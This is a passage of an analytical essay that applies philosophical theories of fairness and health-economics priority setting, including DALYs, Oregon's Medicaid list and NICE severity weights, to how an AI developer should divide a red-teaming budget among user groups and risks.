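A common refinement is leximin. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured it where a more specific rule was needed. If two plans are equally good for the worst-off person, the developer compares them for the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Leximin changes nothing in the worked example, because every extra day can still lower the highest risk, so no tie arises.

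Leximin matters when more testing stops helping the worst-off group. Suppose testers can find nothing more to fix for users in crisis after 150 days. Harm to those users stays at about 2,230 units per million whatever the developer does next, so plain maximin permits wasting the other 250 days. Leximin assigns about 240 of them to the language group and 10 to general adults. Total harm is still about 13,600 units, whereas using the 250 days where they prevent the most harm would reduce it to about 5,070. Leximin is therefore still open to Harsanyi's complaint that small gains for a few override large gains for many.

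Limiting the rule to basic interests helps more. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that an arrangement should be acceptable first in terms of everyone's most basic claims, then their next most basic. A developer could likewise give absolute priority to preventing death and serious injury, and divide the remaining testing days in the ordinary way. Tests of cooking advice would then never take days away from tests for suicide risk. But in Harsanyi's antibiotic case both patients need the drug to stay alive, so the restriction doesn't settle who should get it. It also doesn't settle when the developer should move on to other risks, since some risk of death always remains. The developer could move on once each person's risk falls to a fixed limit, known as a protection floor, but then the rule is no longer maximin.

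Harsanyi did allow that maximin can be useful as an approximation, partly because it depends less on precise comparisons of how much different people gain. This helps in red teaming, where severity is hard to measure. To apply maximin, the developer needs to know who is in most danger, but can be quite wrong about how much more danger they are in. If the severity of a crisis harm drops from 10 units to 3, users in crisis lose all 57 of their days under the expected-harm rule but still get 255 days under maximin, because they are still in more danger than anyone else.

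Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Rawls wanted a model of autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi wanted a completely impersonal judgement. If Moehler is right, better calculations won't settle the dispute, but they can show what one gives up by following each ideal.

### Extra weight instead of absolute priority

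Prioritarianism gives the worst off some extra weight, which places it between counting all harm equally and caring only about the worst off. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls it the Priority View in *Equality or Priority?* and points out that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worst off. He leaves it to judgement how large that benefit must be.

Parfit distinguishes the Priority View from a belief in equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that harms only the better off, and helps nobody, is in one way an improvement. Someone who holds the Priority View has no reason to think so. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody else were lower down.

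On the Priority View, the problem with the expected-harm rule is that it leaves speakers of the rarely tested language at 1,000 units per million people when the developer could have helped them. The rule also widens the gap in risk between these speakers and general adults, but only by making general adults safer, which is not a loss on this view.

One way to quantify this view is to square each person's expected harm before adding up the total. A small reduction in someone's risk then counts in proportion to the risk they still face. At the start, the same small reduction counts a hundred times as much for a user in crisis as for a general adult, and this extra weight shrinks as testing makes users in crisis safer. Raising expected harm to a power between 1 and 2 gives less priority to the worst-protected people. At the start, the reduction for the user in crisis counts about 2.5 times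 as much with a power of 1.2, and ten times as much with a power of 1.5.

| How the developer divides 400 days | General adults | Rarely tested language | Users in crisis | Misuse | Harm left (units) | Highest harm per million people (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 218 | 0 | 57 | 126 | 4,407 | 5,679 |
| Priority, power of 1.2 | 176 | 22 | 118 | 84 | 4,869 | 3,065 |
| Priority, power of 1.5 | 131 | 54 | 177 | 39 | 6,347 | 1,707 |
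| Priority, power of 2 | 83 | 83 | 233 | 0 | 8,971 | 971 |
| Maximin for individuals | 0 | 85 | 315 | 0 | 14,514 | 428 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 400 because of rounding.)

Small departures from the expected-harm rule add relatively little harm. Raising risks to the power of 1.2 leaves about 10 per cent more total harm but cuts the highest individual risk by 46 per cent and gives the language group 22 days. Going from squared risks to maximin, however, adds about 5,500 units of harm, more than the total left under the expected-harm rule. A developer who finds both Rawls and Harsanyi persuasive therefore has good reason to choose a mild form of priority, even without a principled way to pick the exact power.

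These figures measure only the danger from one product, while Parfit was writing about how well people's lives go. He considers three standards: who is worse off over a whole life, who is worse off now, and who has the more urgent need. A user in crisis is very badly off now but may otherwise have a long and fortunate life. Someone who gets bad advice in a rarely tested language may be poorer over a lifetime but have no urgent need today. By the first standard, the language group might deserve more weight than it gets from squaring its risk. Health agencies that give extra weight to severe illness face a similar choice.

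### Should numbers count at all?

A developer who uses the Priority View still adds up benefits to different people. The philosopher John Taurek questioned that step in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that if a drug can save either one stranger or five others, the five have no stronger claim to it, because nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of survival.

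Most people find this hard to accept, but maximin for individuals ignores numbers in much the same way. The 315 days for users in crisis depend only on the risk to each of them, so a single such user would get the same 315 days as 200,000 do.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also resists adding up different people's claims. According to his contractualism, an action is right only if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, and people may reject a principle only on their own behalf, not for a group. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as Ann's, so contractualists would save Ann.

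The difficulty comes with harms that are closer in size. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save one person from death before sparing any number a very minor harm. Scanlon had considered allowing numbers to count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Voorhoeve turns this kind of limited aggregation into a procedure, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out step by step:

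1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the helper can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The helper adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

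In the worked example, suppose each harm from misuse has a severity of 1 unit, and a harm is relevant if it is at least a tenth as severe as the most severe one. Bad everyday advice is excluded because its severity is 0.1 units, against 10 for a crisis harm. Misuse gets about 235 days and users in crisis get 165. This split fits the feeling that no amount of bad cooking advice outweighs a suicide, and it still gives weight to 4,000 moderately serious harms.

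The cut-off is sharp, however. If each harm from misuse had a severity of 0.9 units, and the yearly total stayed the same, misuse would also get no days and users in crisis would get all 400. No developer can measure severity well enough to justify moving 235 days because of a difference of 0.1 units.

Joe Horton has raised a more theoretical problem, which Hart summarises and tries to answer in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In some versions of limited aggregation, a losing group can overtake a winning group even though the winning group has gained more claims, and stronger ones. In others, merging two winning groups into one and the two losing groups into another can reverse the result. For example, two product teams might each correctly decide to test for grave harms first, but if they merged their budgets, the same principle might require them to test for the milder harms.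 Hart denies that this is fatal, but a developer should at least check whether its priorities depend on how it has divided its teams.

### Complaints before and after the harm

Ann's illness is certain, but testers deal with harms that may or may not happen. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint should depend on the risk they faced beforehand (ex ante) or on the harm someone ends up suffering (ex post).

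The best-known argument for the ex ante view is in Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In an example that Rüger retells, a deadly virus threatens a million children, and there are three possible vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Vaccine 3 completely protects 999,000 children but is certain not to work for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already identify from their genes.

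On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is best, because under either of the others some child will almost certainly die, and death is grounds for a much stronger complaint than a paralysed leg. On the ex ante view, the strongest complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, so Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst. Frick asks what we would choose for one child alone. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. With these values, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 and Vaccine 1 has a value of 8. These values are the same for every child, so we could tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew.

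This reasoning can also explain why numbers matter without adding up people's claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one other person, and none of the six knows which group they are in. Saving the five gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival, while tossing a coin gives each a one-in-two chance, so all six have reason to want the rescuer to save the larger group.

Rüger answers with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes. The villain will either shoot the one hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, or fire at the 25 behind heavy glass, who will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists save Zeta, because no injured hostage has a complaint as strong as hers. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being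 behind the ordinary glass, and an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain fires at that glass, against 9.52 otherwise. On the ex ante view, we should then let the person behind the ordinary glass die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change whom we save.

The ex post view also has a problem, because it seems to forbid too much. If millions of people face a tiny risk of death, one of them will probably die, and on this view that person's complaint outweighs any ordinary benefit to the others. James presents this as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Contractualists who look at actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks of most public policies, but if they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis.

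### Which view fits testing?

The ex ante view seems at first to suit testing better, because a developer divides the budget before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, the strength of each person's claim on the next tester-day is how much that day would lower their own expected harm. In the worked example, the reduction is always one-hundredth of the risk they still face, so meeting the strongest claim first gives users in crisis 315 days and the language group 85. Maximin for individuals gives the same split, which is very different from the cost-benefit answer that James worries about.

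On the ex post view, the language group has no special claim. Its members are ten times as likely as general adults to get bad everyday advice, but a victim in either group suffers the same slight harm. Users in crisis have by far the strongest complaints, and even after 400 days of red-teaming for them alone, about four grave harms a year would remain. If the developer compares the person another day would save with the person it would give better cooking advice, users in crisis get the whole budget. If the developer compares only the worst complaint under each plan, it can't choose between them, because somebody suffers a grave harm under every plan.

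Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, limits the ex post view to foreseeable harms, roughly those where each of *n* people has at least a one-in-*n* chance of being the victim. The developer would need about 530 days of testing to lower the risk to each of the 200,000 users in crisis to one in 200,000. Until then, the gravest complaint would still take priority.

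The ex ante view's answer is unstable because it depends on whether the developer can tell in advance who will be in crisis. Suppose the 200,000 users in crisis will come from the 100 million general adults, and in January nobody can tell who they will be. Each adult then has a one-in-500 chance of a crisis. Harmful crisis replies add only 20 units per million people to each adult's expected harm, on top of 100 from bad everyday advice. A developer who lowered the highest individual risk as it stood in January would give 292 days to the language group, 108 to everyday advice for general adults and none to crisis replies. The faults and the eventual victims would be the same as when users in crisis got 315 days.

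This is Rüger's objection applied to a testing budget instead of glass boxes, and it seems decisive against relying on the ex ante view alone. A developer who reserves testing days for "users in crisis" is already thinking about whoever will be in that position, even though nobody knows yet who they are.

The objection is stronger for software because some of its failures are systematic. Others are random, like those of Vaccine 2, since a model may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. But if a model reliably misses hints of suicidal thinking, people who hint instead of speaking plainly are already in the position of the children with the wrong genes, except that nobody has identified them. Rüger notes that Frick would accept a vaccine like this if finding those children were very expensive, given "justifiable limits on the resources" that we can be expected to spend on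 finding out. Red teaming is a way of finding out, so a developer can't use that clause to decide how much testing is enough without already knowing what limit is justifiable.

Other contractualists look for a position in between. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer would discount a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance. By that standard, a developer could discount complaints about random failures, but it couldn't discount complaints about a systematic fault just because it hasn't identified the victims.

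Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, considers someone who must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The chance of a death is the same either way. Zameska argues that contractualists should destroy the box, because they owe a justification to people who exist, and there may be nobody in the box. By the same reasoning, a developer might test for confirmed users before testing in a language that perhaps none of its users speak. That would be a poor policy if the developer hadn't checked who uses its product, because it could keep treating neglected users as merely possible ones by avoiding the check.

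Knowing a victim's identity can also shift money from prevention to treatment. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* examines whether treating people who already have AIDS should come before prevention that could save more lives, and Rüger rejects Frick's argument for giving identified people priority. A developer faces a similar choice after a tragedy becomes public. It can spend its red-teaming time on the failure in the news or on faults that endanger a larger number of unidentified people.

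### Does a developer owe more than a charity does?

So far, the argument has considered only the size of the risk, as a charity might when deciding which strangers to help. Unlike the charity, a developer has released the product that harms people, and usually earns money from it.

Endörfer uses air travel to discuss this difference. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. A stranger who finds Jeb should stop the bleeding and get him to a hospital. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks that those who permit air travel owe more. They must take proper care to prevent accidents and compensate anyone they injure.

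Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain the compensation. Giving 50 cents to every person under the flight paths costs $5 million, the same as giving $500,000 to each of the ten expected victims, and both have the same expected value for each person. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. Risk-averse people may prefer insurance to the 50 cents, but Endörfer thinks a somewhat larger advance payment would overcome that preference and the result would be just as callous.

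Red teaming is part of the care that a developer owes. Jeb's closest counterparts in the worked example are the third parties who suffer from misuse. A woman shown in a faked intimate picture may never have used the product, and she gets nothing in return for the risk. But third parties get no red-teaming days under maximin or when the developer squares each person's risk, because their risk is only 40 units of harm per million people. This is a serious weakness in both rules, which take account of how much danger a person is in but not who created it or who benefits from it. The misuser bears much of the blame, but that doesn't excuse a developer who could have made the misuse harder.

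A developer also has less excuse than a charity for a small budget. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. A charity has to work with what donors give it, but a developer can pay for more tester-days, delay a release or withhold a dangerous feature. So a developer that tells someone harmed by its product "We had only 400 days" has a weaker answer than a charity that couldn't afford to help someone. Cai's principle can't require endless testing, since every extra day lowers the risk a little and delay hurts users too. But it does require the developer to explain why its budget isn't larger.

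Compensation can't substitute for protection against the gravest harms. Money can't bring back someone who has died, and a family may be unable to prove that a chatbot's reply contributed to a suicide. A developer has a stronger duty to prevent harms it can't make up for afterwards.

However, many failures towards users in crisis are omissions. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT didn't directly assist suicide, but it often failed to offer a hotline. If a user would otherwise have spoken to nobody, the developer is closer to the stranger who finds Jeb in the field, and owes help mainly because helping takes little effort. If the user turned to the chatbot instead of a parent or a doctor, the missing hotline may have left them worse off than if the chatbot hadn't existed, and the developer's duty is closer to the airline's. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to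 find out whom its users in crisis would have talked to without the chatbot.

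## What can global health teach about ranking needs?

A developer who wants to give extra weight to the worst-protected people has to decide how much. Health agencies have made similar decisions for more than thirty years, often in public, and a developer can learn from their mistakes as well as their methods.

### Death and illness on one scale

Some diseases kill a few people and others make many people ill. To compare them, health economists count lost years of healthy life. Their usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which researchers developed for a World Bank report in 1993, as *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* recounts. It has two parts:

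DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The first part multiplies the number of deaths by the standard life expectancy at the age of death. The second multiplies the number of cases by how long they last and by a disability weight, which ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. One DALY is therefore one lost year of healthy life. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) counts healthy years instead of lost ones, so its scale is reversed, as *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* points out.

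Suppose a disease kills 100 people in a year, each of whom would otherwise have lived 40 more years, and makes another 1,000 people ill for two years with a disability weight of 0.3. The deaths account for 100 × 40 = 4,000 DALYs and the illness for 1,000 × 2 × 0.3 = 600, for a total of 4,600. A vaccine that costs $100,000 and prevents a tenth of the deaths and cases averts 460 DALYs, at about $217 each. A drug that costs $50,000 and halves the length of the illness, but prevents no deaths, averts 300 DALYs, at about $167 each. The drug averts fewer DALYs in total but ranks first because it averts more per dollar.

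Global health can teach us to rank needs by cost-effectiveness. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) proposed the ratio of net costs to net health benefits as an index for setting priorities. *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage* (2014), written by a World Health Organization group of ethicists, economists and doctors, estimates that $1,000 spent on adding vitamin A and zinc to food saves almost 60 healthy life years, while the same money spent on kidney dialysis saves 0.02. When one option is 3,000 times as good as another, a crude measure is enough to choose between them. In the worked example, the first tester-day on the best pair prevents only ten times as much harm as the first on the worst, so errors in the inputs can easily change the order.

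A health agency can often work down a ranked list of treatments, paying for the first for everyone who needs it before starting on the second. That makes sense if the last patient gains about as much as the first. Red-teaming has diminishing returns, so a developer does better to divide its testing days among several populations and risks.

DALYs could replace some of the invented severity units. If a 20-year-old dies by suicide and standard life expectancy is 86 years, the loss is 66 DALYs. A three-day stomach upset from bad cooking advice, with a disability weight of 0.1, loses about 0.0008 DALYs. If one harmful crisis reply in a thousand leads to such a death, the average harmful reply causes a loss of 0.066 DALYs, as much as 80 stomach upsets. That is close to the ratio of 100 in the worked example. If only one in 10,000 does, the ratio drops to 8. Nobody has measured how many harmful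 crisis replies lead to a death. DALYs also leave out harms other than ill health, such as stolen money or the humiliation of appearing in a faked intimate picture.

### What happened in Oregon

In 1987, Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid wide publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, proposed to cover everyone below the poverty line but pay for fewer treatments. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) reports that only 57 per cent of people below that line had previously been eligible for Medicaid.

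An eleven-member commission in Oregon set out to rank nearly all medical treatments to decide which ones to drop. DiPrete and Coffman, who were both on the state's staff, describe the work in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The commission asked hundreds of specialists how well thousands of treatments worked for particular conditions. It also surveyed 1,001 residents on how badly problems such as shortness of breath affect a person's health. Then it put costs and benefits into a formula.

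Oregon released a first list of about 2,000 procedures in May 1990. Perry and Hotze (2011) write in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that it might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. Every commissioner found the ranking unacceptable. DiPrete and Coffman explain that cheap, very effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

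Invented figures show how this can happen. If straightening a child's teeth costs $100 and adds 0.05 healthy years, each healthy year costs $2,000. If treating a grave illness costs $20,000 and adds four healthy years, each costs $5,000, so ranking by cost per healthy year puts the teeth first. This is the same problem as letting many pieces of bad cooking advice outweigh a suicide.

The formula is a less likely cause of appendicitis's ranking. If an operation costs $5,000 and gives a young patient 50 more healthy years, each year costs only $100. A $50 tooth cap would have to be worth half a healthy year to match that. The cause was probably poor data, as the commission lacked outcome studies for most treatments and had to rely on clinicians' judgement.

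The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement last. It used effectiveness and cost only to order treatments within a category. The commissioners then moved items "by hand" where the result still looked wrong. The legislature could not change the order, but it decided how far down the list to fund, and in 1991 it funded the first 587 of more than 700 items.

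Putting lifesaving treatment first follows what the ethicist Albert Jonsen called the rule of rescue. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts his observation that officials let efficiency guide decisions about improving lives but not about saving them. Critics cited in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* reply that the rule may be a psychological trait rather than a moral principle, and that it unfairly favours patients we can identify. A developer can avoid the second problem by giving priority to lethal failures, whether or not anyone knows who the victims will be.

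In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan on the grounds that it undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. The commission had to discard its telephone survey and use a different method, yet Bodenheimer reports that 85 per cent of items kept almost the same rank. This agreement may mean the order was robust, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the commissioners' judgement also influenced both lists.

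The plan started in 1994 and added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid in three years. The list itself saved little, because treatments below the line accounted for only about 10 per cent of spending. Perry and Hotze note that some observers credited a cigarette tax and managed care instead. When the commission rebuilt the list in 2006, it scored each condition partly on how vulnerable the affected people were, and used cost only to break ties. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, the line has not moved since 2012, and federal officials told the state to phase out the list's legal basis by 1 January 2027.

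A developer can learn from Oregon to try a formula on familiar cases before relying on it. If the result gives users in crisis no testing days, staff should first look for a bad input, then ask whether the rule leaves out something important. They may still need to move days by hand, but they should record each change and why they made it, so that others can tell judgement from calculation.

### Efficiency with extra weight for the worse-off

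The WHO group started with cost-effectiveness and used other criteria to settle close cases. In its hypothetical example for Kenya, each healthy year of life gained through tuberculosis treatment costs less than a tenth of the country's yearly income per person, so the treatment gets high priority at once. Traffic safety rules cost 80 per cent of that income per healthy year, which puts them on the border between high and medium priority. They move up because road accidents often kill young people, who lose the most years of life. Dialysis costs more than 30 times that income per healthy year and gets low priority, even though paying for it would save some families from financial ruin.

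The group also considers some trade-offs generally unacceptable, such as expanding coverage for better-off groups before worse-off groups when the costs and benefits "are not vastly different". Dividing tester-days to prevent the most expected harm makes a similar trade-off. Speakers of the rarely tested language get no days, although a day for them would prevent almost as much harm as the last day for general adults, who were safer to begin with. By the WHO group's reasoning, speakers of that language should get some days.

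Norway judges treatments by three criteria: how much good they do, what they cost and how severe the condition is. Parliament endorsed these criteria in 2016. Officials measure severity for a group of patients by how many healthy life years the average patient stands to lose without the treatment under review. They accept a higher cost when more years are at stake. An expert group had suggested a cost limit three times as high for the most severe conditions as for the least severe.

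England's health agency NICE, which decides whether the National Health Service should pay for new medicines, uses fixed weights. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024; updated September 2026) gives the current values. NICE uses whichever column gives the higher weight.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of remaining healthy life lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
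| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

In one of Wailoo's examples, healthy 20-year-olds can expect 60 more years of full health. Patients with a certain condition can expect 50 years at half quality, or 25 QALYs, so they lose 35 QALYs, or 58 per cent. That loss would be enough for the top weight without discounting, but NICE discounts future years by 3.5 per cent a year, which shrinks the loss to about 14 QALYs and the weight to only 1.2. The way future years are discounted can therefore matter as much as the decision to give severity extra weight.

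NICE now normally accepts a cost of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A medicine that costs £50,000 per QALY would fail, but with a weight of 1.7 its cost counts as about £29,400 and it could pass. The evidence for the weights is limited. The top weight is about the same as the one in an earlier rule for patients near the end of life. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) describes a larger study of public preferences that could inform the weights, but the study's final report isn't due until the end of 2027.

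NICE's weights depend on how sick patients are, not on whether they are poor or belong to a neglected group. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis can include these differences. Analysts estimate how much health each social group gains from a programme and how much it loses because the money can't be spent elsewhere. They then compare the resulting distributions of lifetime health, using an inequality-aversion parameter that sets how much extra weight to give gains to less healthy groups.

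Suppose people in two equally large groups can expect 70 and 60 healthy years respectively. In a common version of the method, an extra year for the second group counts (70/60)^e times as much as one for the first, where e is the parameter. If e is 0, both years count the same. The less healthy group's year counts 17 per cent more if e is 1, and almost five times as much if e is 10. With e at 10, giving everyone 63.2 healthy years would be as good as the unequal split, although the average would be 1.8 years lower. The parameter serves the same purpose as raising each person's risk to a power, which was one way to put Parfit's Priority View into numbers.

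### A weight of 1.7 in the worked example

An evaluator can see how NICE's weights would affect a testing budget by multiplying the starting harm to users in crisis by 1.2 or 1.7, finding the best division again, and then counting the remaining harm without the weights.

| Extra weight | General adults | Rarely tested language | Users in crisis | Misuse | Harm left (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
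| None | 218 | 0 | 57 | 126 | 4,407 |
| 1.2 for users in crisis | 211 | 0 | 69 | 120 | 4,420 |
| 1.7 for users in crisis | 200 | 0 | 92 | 108 | 4,509 |
| 1.7 for users in crisis and the language group | 194 | 17 | 86 | 103 | 4,557 |

A weight of 1.7 raises the time allotted to users in crisis from 57 days to 92. Total harm rises by about 100 units, or 2 per cent, while harm to users in crisis falls by 30 per cent. The extra days prevent about 34 grave harms a year, but general adults suffer about 2,200 more slight harms and misuse causes 220 more units of harm. Someone who supports severity weights in medicine would probably accept this trade-off too.

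The weight comes on top of the severity of 10 units that each crisis harm already has. This is reasonable only if the 10 units measure only how bad the harm is for the person. If the clinicians who chose the figure had already raised it because they felt desperate people deserve priority, the developer would count the same concern twice.

Severity weights don't help speakers of the rarely tested language, who face a high risk of slight harm. The last row of the table gives them the same weight because they have been neglected, and they get 17 days. This approach is closer to distributional analysis. A developer therefore has to decide whether to correct for grave harm, poor protection or both.

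### Do life-year measures undervalue disabled people?

The federal objection to Oregon's list applies to every measure of this kind. Suppose an operation would give each of two patients ten more years of life, and one patient has a permanent impairment with a disability weight of 0.3. The operation would gain 7 QALYs for that patient and 10 for the other, so a strict ranking would save the patient without the impairment first. Many disabled people find this insulting, and in 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage.

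Defenders reply that the weights describe health, not a person's worth. Without them, curing an impairment would count for nothing, and disabled people would lose in another way. This is a good reason to keep the weights when measuring improvements in health, but it doesn't justify counting a disabled person's extra years for less. These two uses can be separated, and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, also publishes a measure that counts every added year of life at full value, whoever lives it.

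Another reply is to ask disabled people themselves, who often rate their lives higher than other people imagine. Using their ratings gives more weight to extending their lives, but it also shrinks the measured benefit of treating the impairment. The choice of values can have large effects. NICE commissioned a study that applied its new quality-of-life values, adopted in August 2026, to 39 past decisions. With the same medicines and patients, the typical cost per QALY fell by 12 per cent for cancer medicines but rose by 59 per cent for non-cancer medicines that didn't extend life. The second figure comes from only 11 results.

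Giving extra weight to the worse-off can also help disabled people, depending on which years of their lives are counted. NICE considers only future health, so the years that someone blind since childhood has already lived without sight add no weight. The WHO group prefers to consider whole lives. If the costs and gains were equal, it would give an adult who lost their sight early in life priority over an otherwise healthy person with a moderate mobility problem.

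For a developer, the danger of undercounting the deaths of people who are already ill is greatest with users in crisis. If severe depression had a weight of 0.6, a strict calculation would assume that a depressed 20-year-old would have stayed depressed for life, and would count their suicide as a loss of 26 healthy years instead of 66. A developer who uses DALYs to measure severity should count every death in full, whatever the victim's health.

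### A fair process

People who know all these arguments still disagree about the right weights. The philosopher Norman Daniels, a member of the WHO group, and the psychiatrist James Sabin concluded that a health agency should therefore be able to defend how it decides. Their framework, called Accountability for Reasonableness, has four conditions:

1. The agency publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
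2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the agency can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Someone makes sure that the agency meets the first three conditions.

No major AI developer publishes enough to meet the first condition for its testing budget. A developer could start by stating what share of its testing days went to each pair of population and risk, and why. Speakers of a rarely tested language could then ask why they got none, and offer evidence of failures. However, publishing a full list would also show attackers which areas are thinly tested, so the details about misuse might have to go to a regulator or an outside auditor instead.

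Critics object that a fair process can still produce a bad answer, and the four conditions don't help anyone choose between weights of 1.2 and 1.7. An open process can also favour people with time and education. Bodenheimer found that two-thirds of the people at Oregon's community forums were health care providers and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid. A developer that invites comments online would probably hear more from researchers than from people in crisis, so it would need to seek out the people it has neglected.

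Participants' views also depend on what they know about trade-offs. In a public dialogue that NICE ran, few people understood at first that paying for a new treatment displaces other care. Once they learned this, many took a more nuanced view of giving severe conditions extra weight. A developer that asks the public about priorities should likewise show which tests it would drop, because almost everyone will support more testing for suicidal users if it appears to require no cuts elsewhere.

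### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Health programmes had to re-rank their work at short notice when rich countries cut foreign aid. In January 2025 the US government froze most of its aid, including PEPFAR, its HIV programme. A waiver in February let PEPFAR resume treatment, testing and the prevention of transmission from mother to child, but allowed preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. This excluded other people at high risk, such as sex workers and gay men. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria later cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already awarded and asked countries to protect lifesaving services. In September 2025 the US State Department promised to keep paying for medicines, tests and front-line health workers during the 2026 financial year, while reducing spending on technical support and administration.

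These programmes mostly protected people already in treatment, along with mothers and babies. The case for that is strong, because patients who stop taking HIV drugs can become ill and infect others. But preventive drugs for people at high risk can also avert many infections, and excluding those people is hard to defend on grounds of either efficiency or concern for the worse-off. Permission to reopen also wasn't enough for some clinics, which couldn't get paid because the staff and payment systems they relied on were gone. The cuts also interrupted household health surveys in many countries, which made it harder to find out who was being harmed.

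A cut to a testing budget can produce similar exclusions. If the developer in the worked example had only 200 days, the expected-harm rule would give 146 to general adults, 54 to misuse and none to users in crisis. With a weight of 1.7, users in crisis would keep 25 days, and total harm would be about 7,830 units instead of 7,650. It is better to agree on such a weight before a cut, when nobody yet knows which team will lose days. The developer should also protect the reviewers and engineers who turn findings into repairs.

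### Where the analogy fails

Health agencies know far more about the size of their problems than AI developers do. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) provides estimates for 204 countries and territories. For many treatments, agencies also have randomised trials that show how much good another dollar would do. Oregon's commissioners made their ranking with much less evidence, so a developer can still make one, but it should expect larger errors. Its evidence will also go out of date faster than a vaccine trial, which stays useful for years, because a repair that works on one model may fail on the next.

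Public agencies also have a mandate that companies lack. NICE argues that the elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, and Oregon's legislators decided how far down the state's list funding would go. An AI developer sets its own budget, and most of the people it could harm have no vote on the amount.

Health care does involve some strategic behaviour. Doctors in Oregon sometimes chose a diagnosis above the funding line for a patient whose illness was below it, and a testing team could similarly relabel its work to qualify for extra weight. But the doctors were trying to get their patients treated, and health agencies don't face anyone trying to increase the disease burden. Mosquitoes don't move to a district because it has the fewest bed nets, whereas a fraudster who finds that a chatbot's safeguards are weak in one language can switch to it the same afternoon.

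## What changes when an attacker chooses the target?

So far, the worked example has used the same formula for deliberate misuse as for accidents. Accidents such as bad cooking advice are a chance risk, and the formula works for them because nobody goes looking for the questions that testers missed. Misuse is a strategic risk, which means that it comes from an adversary who sees or guesses the defences and then chooses where to attack.

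### Chance and strategy at two sites

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that defending against chance and defending against an adversary call for different allocations. Its model has linear returns, meaning that each unit of defence at a given site prevents the same amount of harm. Against chance, the defender should concentrate resources on the sites where a unit prevents the most harm, but against an adversary, the defender should spread them to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither approach divides resources in proportion to risk, which is the common practice.

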